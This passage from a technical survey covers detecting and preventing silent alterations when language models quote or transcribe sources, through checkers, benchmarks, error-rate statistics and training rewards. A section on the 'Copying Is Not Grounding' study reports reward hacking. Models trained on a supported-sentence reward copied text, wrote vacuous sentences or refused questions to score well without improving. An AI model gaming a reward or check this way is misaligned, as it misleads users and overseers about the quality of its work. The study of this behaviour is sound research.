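$$R = \sum_{e \in E} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{found}(e) + \text{fixed}(e)\big) \;-\; 0.1 \cdot \max\big(0,\ |\hat{E}| - |E|\big),$$

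where $E$ is the set of real errors and $\hat{E}$ the set of corrections the model proposed. The last term charges the model for proposing more corrections than there are errors, so it can't score well by listing every word. The charge is mild, though. Once a model has proposed as many corrections as there are errors, another guess costs 0.1 and earns at least 0.5 if it finds a further error, so it pays off on average with anything over a 20% chance of doing so.

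After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was better at telling faulty images from clean ones, and its score on that task rose from 37.1 to 68.7. But it was no better at locating the wrong words, where its score fell slightly from 17.7 to 17.3.

### Changes the model doesn't register

ReViCo tests whether a model can find someone else's mistakes when asked. Flagging its own changes is a different task, because a model that reads "prbolem" as "problem" has no signal that it changed the word. As described earlier, one model's attention to corrupted words rose, but this is only weak evidence that models detect the corrupted words they rewrite.

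In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession", a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty. A confession could disclose that the model had modernised two spellings, but even an honest one would leave out changes the model hadn't detected, such as a misread word.

Having the model check the source again may catch some of these cases. The models that altered handwritten equations could read the same digit correctly when asked about it alone, so asking about each number separately could expose corrections that the model would not have reported. This would not catch a word that the model misreads both times.

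Gardella and colleagues suggest another approach, using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. Software could flag every word below some threshold, whether or not the model marked it as doubtful. Nobody knows yet whether invented or substituted words have noticeably lower probabilities than accurate ones. If the language prior caused the error, the model may assign as high a probability to "problem" as to the words that are on the page.

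## Detecting and measuring altered quotations

A program with both the quotation and the source text can list every difference between them, including changes that a model can't flag because it doesn't detect them. The program still has to find the right passage and separate harmless differences from those that change the meaning.

### Checking a quotation step by step

Suppose the leader of an imaginary council issues this statement: "We don't expect the repairs to cost more than £48 million, unless steel prices rise again, and the bridge will reopen in May." An article written with a model's help quotes her as saying: “We don’t expect the repairs to cost more than £43 million, and the bridge will reopen in May.” A checker can work through the quotation in six steps:

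1. Find the quoted spans. The program collects the text between quotation marks or in indented blocks, and records which source each span should come from.
2. Normalise only the differences declared in advance. Here, curly apostrophes become straight and line breaks become spaces, while capitals, digits and all other punctuation stay as they are.
3. Search the source for an exact match. The apostrophe no longer matters, but the search still fails.
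4. Align the quotation word by word with the nearest passage in the source.
5. Classify each difference as a substitution, an omission or another kind of deviation.
6. Rate its effect on meaning. The program can treat every changed number, name or negation as material until a person decides otherwise. A person or a model has to judge most other changes.

| Source | Quotation | Kind | Effect on meaning |
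| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| don't | don’t | Declared in advance | None |
| £48 million | £43 million | Substitution | Material, because the limit drops by £5 million |
| unless steel prices rise again | Missing, with no ellipsis | Omission | Material, because the forecast loses its condition |

The first step is much harder if the checker also covers paraphrased statements. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, asked 13 models to pull out every quoted or paraphrased statement attributed to a source in 43 news articles. Only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 80% accuracy.

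For the fourth step, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, provide a method that needs no language model. Their program slides windows of 70% to 130% of the quotation's length along the page and compares each window $w$ with the quotation $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,w) = \frac{\text{LCS}(q,w)}{\max(|q|,|w|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of words that occur in both texts in the same order. In the example, 17 of the quotation's 18 words occur in order in the 23-word source sentence, so the best score is 17/23, or 0.74. The program requires at least 0.8, so it would report no match. If the number were the only change, the score would be 22/23, or 0.96, and the program would highlight the sentence as a match.

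That suits its purpose of helping readers locate evidence in a PDF. A tool that checks wording should use the score only to find the passage, then report every difference, however high the score.

### What exact matching gets wrong

Exact matching raises false alarms when the formatting differs. Liu and colleagues searched for 18,580 quotations in the PDFs of 1,020 chemistry papers. Plain text search located 43.6% of them, and their program located about 92%. Most of the quotations the plain search missed were therefore in the PDFs, but line breaks, dashes, superscripts or citation markers prevented an exact match.

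Normalisation removes these false alarms, but each rule can also hide a real change. The checker in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) deletes all spaces. This does no harm in Chinese, but in English it would make "not able" match "notable". It also applies a standard Unicode conversion called NFKC, which turns 10² into 102. The rules can greatly affect the results too. By this checker's standard, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were verbatim, but the figure rose to 59.4% when the researchers also ignored punctuation. (Their prompt hadn't asked for exact copying, so neither figure measures how well the model can copy.)

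One solution is to report several grades of match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models answering 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models had guideline text in their input and had to support every claim with a verbatim quotation from it.

| Model | Exact quotations | Match after normalising case and symbols | Match with a marked cut | Claims fully supported by a valid quotation |
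| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 0% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 24.9% |

The strongest models quoted almost perfectly with no special training, but they could choose short passages themselves, which is easier than copying whatever a user asks for. Cuts marked with an ellipsis need closer checking, because a checker that allows them would accept "The tenant may … sublet the premises" even if the missing word were "not".

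The last column shows that an exact quotation can fail to support the claim beside it. Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation mentioned only the dose and purpose. When a model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the unsupported details were therefore in the source but not in the quotation.

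Exact matching also misses quotations that are accurate word for word but misleading out of context. If a critic calls a drug trial "a triumph of publicity over evidence", an advertisement that quotes only "a triumph" will pass. A checker can't determine whether the quotation is fair, but it can show the whole source sentence beside it.

### Similarity scores and entailment models

Many programs accept a quotation if it is similar enough to the source. A common measure of similarity is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching words or characters and $T$ is the total number in both texts. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how original a research paper is, counts a quotation as verified if it scores above 0.6. The checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" at 0.8 or higher, and *mimeo* (2026), which compiles experts' published advice, uses a threshold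 of 0.82.

These programs calculate similarity in slightly different ways, but the council leader's quotation would score about $2 \times 17/(18+23) = 0.83$, above all three thresholds, despite the wrong number and the missing condition. Dropping "not" from a 20-word sentence gives a score of 0.97. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer quotation.

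*mimeo* accepts any quotation under 20 characters without checking it, so it would accept ChatGPT's false quotation of Justin Trudeau, "stupid trade war". The checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* compares each quotation with a whole passage. A perfect 100-character quotation from a 500-character passage can therefore score at most $200/600 = 0.33, and the program would label it inaccurate.

Some checkers compare meaning instead of letters, using embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *CoVeGAT* (Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2025) tested such a quote checker on 500 statements, and it judged 482 correctly. Its errors included missing a change from "42 million" to "41 million", which barely changed the vector. All the errors described in the paper are false statements that passed, so the test set may have contained no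 genuine statements, and the result doesn't show how often the checker would wrongly reject them.

Bader and colleagues also asked seven chat models to judge 1,000 statements, half of them altered, and the models' accuracy ranged from 28.2% to 82.5%. The statements came from a fact-checking dataset and the prompt included no source, so the experiment tested what the models knew about the world, not whether they could compare a quotation with its source. Claude 3 Opus answered "cannot determine" for 55.7% of the statements, which is a reasonable response without a source.

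Entailment models predict whether one text follows from another. Even a perfect one would be the wrong tool for checking quotations, because an altered quotation can follow from its source and still mislead. Clause 11 of the imaginary lease says "The tenant may not paint the walls without the landlord's written consent." A quotation that leaves out "written" follows from the clause, since a tenant with no consent has no written consent, but its reader will think that spoken consent is enough.

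Real entailment models are far from perfect. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which covers summaries of clinical trials, the best entailment score correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness across 51 examples, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims. *PrefixNLI* (2025) tested the checker MiniCheck on unfinished sentences from two datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 72.9 on one dataset and 33.3 on the other. A good result on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on another.

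### Language models as judges

A language model can judge whether a change matters in context, which a similarity score can't, but its reliability depends on the kind of change. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step in correct mathematical solutions with a plausible but illogical one, often by changing a number or an operator. The model judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% across different kinds of edit.

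Judges had more trouble with changes of emphasis. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. When a second model also had to approve each edit, at most 18% passed. In a quotation, such a change could replace "concerned" with "alarmed".

Judges can also give different verdicts on identical text. When the researchers presented accepted edits again in a new order, the judges accepted only 86% to 94% of them. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks, and rewording the request made them less consistent on all four.

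Liu and colleagues, whose taxonomy of citation errors appeared earlier, tested eight models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All were good at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but 431 of the 949 incorrect citations had no support at all in the source, which is easier to notice than one altered word. The models were much worse at naming the type of error. In thinking mode, their F1 was 0.73 to 0.87 for changed numbers but only 0.39 to 0.55 for changed names and other specific details. In their written reasoning, they tended to correct an altered name before judging the citation, which is the same kind of silent correction that a judge is supposed to detect.

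### Finding missing text

Judges are especially poor at noticing omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The test had 4,302 examples from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Here are the F1 scores of four of the models:

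| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

No model scored above 40.0 on code, although a simple program could solve every example. Scores also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single dropped sentence would be especially hard to detect. Part of this drop may come from how F1 is calculated, because each wrongly listed line lowers the score more when there are few real omissions to find.

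Three of the models did far better at finding added lines than omitted ones, with F1 scores for added lines near 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, so they would have stood out in a poem or a program, and the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

Fu and colleagues suspect that attention causes the difficulty, because a model can attend only to tokens that are present and a deleted line leaves none. Putting "<missing line>" in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code from 35.7 to 64.9. This fits their explanation, although the marker also showed where each gap was.

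The models tested in AbsenceBench are now old, but newer ones still have trouble noticing when something is missing, at least in pictures. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, recognised that an object lacked an essential part in 39.6% to 70.1% of edited images, compared with 97.6% for people.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was correct and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a judge, each given the consultation transcript, scored both notes. The judges ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a removed fact. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

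The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

Quotations are an easier case, because a program can find every missing word by comparing the texts. The judge then only has to rate the effect of the omission. For example, it can be told that the council leader's quotation leaves out "unless steel prices rise again" and asked whether this matters.

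### The DAISY test and its faulty reference text

All these comparisons assume that the reference text is right. *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, from the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, describes a test in which the reference text was wrong. The test used a single 317-page report with about 70,000 words of comparable prose. The title's two million words apparently come from running nine conversion tools on the report, several of them many times.

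The testers first compared a transcription by Gemini 3.5 Flash with text Adobe Acrobat exported from the PDF. They left out the tables, matched paragraphs of at least 100 characters, and compared them word by word. The two versions differed in 3.34% of words, which looked like one error in every thirty words.

The testers then checked the differences against the printed pages and found that most of the errors were in the exported text. The PDF's hidden text layer had about 478 words split by hyphens, such as "estab-lished", and about 175 with wrong letters, such as "COvID-19". These cases may not account for all of the roughly 2,300 differing words, though one split word can count as several differences.

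Only four of the differences were genuine changes by Gemini. It corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name, and changed the surname Mae to Mac. The raw figure had therefore overstated the model's error rate several hundredfold. A faulty reference can also hide errors. If someone had already corrected "theme" in the reference text, the comparison would count a faithful transcription as an error and miss a silent correction.

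Errors can also vary between runs. After the testers told Gemini to copy character for character, it made zero to two changes in each of five runs, and not always the same ones. Another tool, Equalify Reflow, changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" in only one run out of five. By contrast, Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in every run. The test provides no evidence about accuracy in tables and short paragraphs, which often contain important numbers and names.

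Faulty reference texts are a problem in medicine too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

### Building a benchmark

A benchmark can avoid much of this trouble by starting with a text that people have checked and adding errors deliberately. Oddities planted in the source, such as the corrupted words in FaithC4, test whether a model preserves them when copying, and altered quotations test whether a checker catches the changes.

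Each test item should have only one planted change, or nobody can tell which change the checker noticed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) instructs a model to broaden a scientific claim while keeping its facts, style and approximate length the same. This prevents a checker from spotting the altered sentences just because they are longer.

The benchmark also needs harmless changes that a checker should ignore. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs edits that should reverse a verdict with layout changes and paraphrases that should leave it unchanged. A test of quotations, however, should count paraphrases as errors.

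Designers then have to confirm that each planted error worked. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The planted items should include names, numbers and negations, with enough of each to report separate scores. They should also include words like "unless", "may" and "must". The same errors should appear in short and long documents, and in documents with and without repeated clauses, because models more easily lose track of their position in long or repetitive text. Unpublished sources are best, since a model may have memorised a famous one.

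A benchmark should also score flags separately from the text. Suppose the designers plant the misspelling "Febuary" in a source and ask for an exact transcription with a note on any suspected errors:

| Transcription | Note | Text score | Flag score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Febuary" | The source has this spelling | Correct | Correct |
| "Febuary" | None | Correct | Missed |
| "February" | The source has "Febuary" | Wrong | Correct |
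| "February" | None | Wrong | Missed |
| "Febuary" | A correctly spelled word is wrong | Correct | Missed, plus a false alarm |

A single average would give the second and third results the same score, although the second is a perfect copy and the third openly departs from the request. The rate of silent material alterations is the most important figure and should be reported separately.

### How many quotations to check

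A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a model alters a share $p$ of quotations, the chance of seeing no alterations in $n$ independent quotations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean quotations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean quotations, and more if any alterations turn up:

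| Alterations found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Quotations needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, all 682 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations were exact. If the quotations were independent, the upper bound on the rate of inexact quotations would be 3/682, or 0.44%. But they came from answers to only 222 questions, and quotations in the same answer may share a cause of error. Treating each answer as one observation gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the share of answers with an inexact quotation.

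Correlated errors can also greatly weaken a larger test. Suppose 3,000 quotations come from 100 documents, 30 from each, and errors within a document have a correlation of 0.1. The quotations then provide about as much information as $3{,}000/(1 + 29 \times 0.1) \approx 770$ independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Taking one quotation from each of 3,000 documents would avoid this.

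The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every alteration. If it catches only 80%, the tester needs 3,750 quotations with none flagged, instead of 3,000. The bound applies only to the model and kind of text tested, so 3,000 clean quotations from news articles wouldn't establish a low error rate for tables of drug doses.

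## Training models to reproduce sources exactly

A program that finds altered quotations in finished text can also score a model's attempts during training. Developers can teach copying through examples, comparisons or scores, and these methods differ in how much a single wrong word matters.

### Examples, comparisons and scores

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Training lowers the average loss over the $T$ tokens of the correct answer:

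$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \ln P(t_k \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Suppose a 500-token example answer includes a 30-token quotation from the Constitution, and the model gives "chuse" a probability of 0.2. Raising this to 0.8 would make the model write "chuse" instead of "choose", but it would lower the average loss by only $\ln 4/500$, or about 0.003. Making each of the 470 tokens outside the quotation 0.3% more probable would lower the loss by about as much. The loss also doesn't depend on meaning, so a missing "not" adds no more to it than a modernised spelling if the correct tokens were equally hard to predict.

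When training examples consist entirely of copied text, no other tokens contribute to the loss. The total loss then equals $-\ln P(\text{perfect copy})$, so it falls only when the model copies better. But this doesn't guarantee exact copying, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier still failed to copy repetitive strings.

A model trained to imitate examples also learns any errors in them. If a model wrote the example transcripts and silently corrected some spellings, the model trained on them learns to do the same.

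Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

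Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model may depart from the original. If the two answers differ only in having "chuse" or "choose", everything before that word cancels out, and the loss depends almost entirely on that word. Pairs like this seem well suited to teaching exact copying, although the two preference methods described below compare whole responses that differ in many places.

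In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The reward can be anything a program can calculate, including exact match. But if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. At an error rate of 0.001 per token, a 5,000-token copy is perfect 0.7% of the time, so only about 5% of groups of eight answers would contain a perfect copy. Long texts therefore need partial credit, which can again make the penalty for a single wrong word small.

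In 2022 Menick and colleagues at DeepMind used human preferences to train GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions with supporting quotations from web pages. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Human raters judged 80% of the answers to one set of factual questions high quality. Software restricted the quotations to text on the page, so the training taught GopherCite which passage to quote rather than how to copy it.

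### Rewarding overlap with a trusted text

Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote Wikipedia from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, introduced a preference method that needs no human raters. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program measures what share of each answer's 25-character stretches appear in Wikipedia:

$$\text{QUIP}(x) = \frac{\text{25-character stretches of } x \text{ found in Wikipedia}}{\text{all 25-character stretches of } x}$$

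The program then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and DPO trains the model to prefer the first.

Zhang and colleagues report that quoting rose by up to 130% relative to the original models. Llama 2 7B's quoting score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on a set of Reddit questions it hadn't been trained on.

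In one example, the original model answered that LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, with four, and then credited two other players with five. The trained model correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar had "won the award a record six times", a phrase that also appears in Wikipedia. But the answer had no quotation marks, so a reader would need the researchers' search tool to tell which words came from Wikipedia.

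Small alterations also lower the score only slightly. Changing one letter in the middle of a 300-character passage breaks 25 of its 276 stretches, so the passage still scores 91%. An answer that quotes a long passage with one mistake can therefore score higher than one that quotes a short passage perfectly.

CopyPasteLLM applies a similar idea to a source in the model's input. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure copying in two ways. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fragments that an answer $A$ shares with the source, then

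$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of the answer that comes from the source, and density rises with the length of the copied fragments. Counted in words, an exact copy of clause 11 of the imaginary lease has a coverage of 100% and a density of 12. The spliced sentence "The tenant may not sublet the premises without the landlord's written consent" also has a coverage of 100%, but its density is 6.2 because it joins a fragment of seven words to one of five. However, many honest answers that quote two short passages would score no higher.

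To create training pairs, Long and colleagues prompted a model for six answers to each question. Three were ordinary answers. For the other three, the model copied more of the source by reordering its sentences, linking them with short transitions, or revising a draft until it contained enough copied text. Programs filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model ranked those that passed. Training with DPO then required only 365 questions.

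The main test was FaithEval, which gives a model a passage that contradicts common knowledge and checks whether its answer follows the passage. CopyPasteLLM, built on Llama-3-8B, scored 92.8%. The best competing method, Context-DPO, scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples. CopyPasteLLM's training data included 241 FaithEval questions, but none from the part used for testing. Context-DPO scored higher than CopyPasteLLM on all three parts of ConFiQA, which Context-DPO had trained on, but CopyPasteLLM beat the methods that hadn't trained on ConFiQA.

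The researchers also added the correct answer to the best high-copying response and wrong answers to the others, so the training pairs taught more than copying. FaithEval results show that the model learned to rely on the source over its memory. That should help it write "chuse", but the test doesn't measure whether the model copies the wording correctly or marks it as a quotation.

### Labelling quotations and checking spans

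In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow each sentence of an answer with the number of the source document, the number of the supporting sentence, and a label for how the source was used. The label is "quotation" for copied wording, "compression" for summaries, or "inference" for conclusions that follow from the source.

The model first imitated 12,540 examples, which GPT-4o had labelled and people had checked. GRPO then used a reward with two parts:

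$$R = \alpha R_{\text{sim}} + \beta R_{\text{prov}}$$

$R_{\text{sim}}$ compares the wording of each sentence with the closest sentence in a reference answer. $R_{\text{prov}}$ is an F1 score for the document numbers, sentence numbers and labels.

GenProve's F1 score for these links was 51.2, compared with 42.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for GPT-5, which had only a prompt to explain the format. Most of the improvement came from imitation, since the model already scored 50.5 before reinforcement learning. GRPO mainly improved the answers as a whole, raising a model judge's rating from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. Without $R_{\text{sim}}$, the F1 rose to 60.3 but the answers got worse.

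The label "quotation" also covers close paraphrases. Suppose the reference answer quotes clause 4 exactly and the model writes "The tenant may sublet the premises", with the right clause number and the label "quotation". The model gets full marks for the link and about 0.92 out of 1 for the wording. The clause numbers are still useful, because a checking program can use them to find the source sentence to compare.

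A stricter reward checks whether extracted words appear in the source at all. Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a model to extract events from news, medical and cybersecurity texts. For each event, it must give the word that signals the event (the trigger) and the people, places or things involved (the arguments). One of the six rewards is

$$R_{\text{grd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_m + s_{\text{arg}}),$$

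where $s_m$ is the share of the model's triggers that appear verbatim in the source and $s_{\text{arg}}$ is the share of its arguments that do. If both triggers and three of the four arguments are in the text, the reward is $\tfrac12(1+0.75) = 0.875$.

Dropping the fourth argument would raise the reward to 1, even if the model's only mistake was misspelling a name that belonged there. The results fit this incentive. Adding $R_{\text{grd}}$ to a basic reward for format and accuracy reduced invented text but increased the number of missing arguments by 2,422, the largest increase of any version tested. With all six rewards, including one for finding as many events and arguments as the reference answer contains, the increase was 956.

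A model reading "No chest pain" could extract "chest pain" as a symptom and receive full credit from $R_{\text{grd}}$. Other rewards have to penalize that error.

In the same experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised the starting model's average F1 only from 16.4 to 16.5, while reinforcement learning with all six rewards raised it to 30.8. Adjali and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning optimises the likelihood of the next token, not the quality of the extraction. But the comparison may understate what supervised fine-tuning can do, because the starting model had already trained on similar tasks and the fine-tuning used a very low learning rate.

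### A reward for supported sentences that taught models to copy

The most direct way to reduce unsupported claims is to reward a model for the share of its sentences that the source supports. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can earn this reward without getting better at writing supported sentences, an example of reward hacking.

Models received questions with retrieved passages. A checking model, MiniCheck, estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence of the answer, and a sentence counted as supported at 50% or more. A sentence counted as copied if at least half its words fell within matching stretches of five or more words, and as authored otherwise.

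Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. On one set of questions, MiniCheck rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. In a different set of answers, human labellers found errors in 12.2% of newly written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker alone doesn't explain the gap.

If $s_a$ is the share of authored sentences that pass, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

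$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\, s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With Qwen's figures, $s_a = 0.847$ and $s_c = 0.958$. Raising the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% increases the reward from 0.87 to 0.94, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. A vacuous sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear somewhere in the response. The paper calls this exact match, but the metric doesn't measure whether a copy is exact.

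| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty for change | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
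| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward, but 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying alone can't explain the score, because copying every sentence at the original pass rate would give only 95.8. The model must also have chosen sentences that were more likely to pass, which is easier in a 14-word answer than in a 74-word one.

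Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. It answered with sentences such as "A film was made", which scored 99.8 on reward but 0.5 on exact match.

Both penalties limited copying, but the model refused more questions instead. The first was a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its original behaviour. It held copying near the original level, but refusals more than doubled. The second subtracted the share of copied words multiplied by $s_c - s_a$, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than an authored one. The model then copied much less, but it refused to answer most questions. Refusing or saying nothing of substance was still safer than writing a sentence that the checker might reject.

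DPO increased copying even when the researchers used only training pairs whose two answers copied almost the same amount. In that version, the share of copied words rose to 44.9%.

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This makes a copied sentence more likely if the answer scores high, and a good sentence the model wrote itself less likely if the answer scores low. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed, GRPO would have raised copied ones almost as often (72.0%) as useful, supported ones the model wrote itself (75.5%).

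### Scoring each sentence separately

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or vacuous. Otherwise, its credit depends on the probability $p$ that the passages support it:

$$r_s = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A sentence with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85, one with 0.6 earns 0.26, and one with 0.5 or less earns nothing. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in all eight sampled answers:

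$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all these credits, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A sentence with no credit always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never makes it more likely just because the sentences around it earned credit. In one example, an answer containing a copied sentence, a vacuous one and a useful one earned the full original reward. GRPO would have reinforced all three sentences, but the new method reinforced only the useful one.

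The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of unsupported authored sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. In every case, the models also copied less, refused less often and wrote fewer vacuous sentences. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B, rejecting 33.2% of its sentences before training and 24.8% after.

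Each test in the formula mattered. When the researchers removed the test for copying, the share of copied words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers was 33.3% instead of 22.2%. When they removed the test for vacuous sentences, the model's error rate on one set of questions doubled.

The relative improvement is more informative than the absolute error rates, because the automatic judge counted sentences as errors only when it rejected them with near certainty. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, even though refusing would have been better. Larger models may behave differently, and the researchers trained each model only once with each competing method.

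### Unmarked copying and marked quotation

Authored-Sentence Credit is an improvement for someone who wants an assistant to explain a source in its own words, but it is the wrong reward for someone who wants a quotation, because its copying test makes no exception for text in quotation marks. Plain faithfulness rewards produce overlap with the source, which isn't the same as verbatim quotation, although Pham and colleagues say these rewards "already deliver" verbatim quotation to those who prefer it.

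Suppose a model misquotes clause 11 of the lease by leaving out "written": "The tenant may not paint the walls without the landlord's consent." The first ten of its 11 words match the source in a single stretch, so the sentence counts as copied. It also follows from the clause, so a good checker will accept it.

| Sentence in the answer | Reward for supported sentences | Authored-Sentence Credit |
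| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact clause, without quotation marks | Full credit | None |
| Exact clause, in quotation marks | Full credit | None |
| Clause in quotation marks, with "written" missing | Full credit | None |
| Accurate paraphrase | Full credit | Credit |

Neither reward encourages a model to add quotation marks or to keep "written" inside them, because both score an accurate quotation, a misquotation and unmarked copying the same. Quote-Tuning and CopyPasteLLM don't reward quotation marks either, and a missing "written" would lower their scores only slightly. A reward for faithful quotation has to identify what the model presents as the source's words and compare exactly that text with the source.

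### Leaving illegible characters blank

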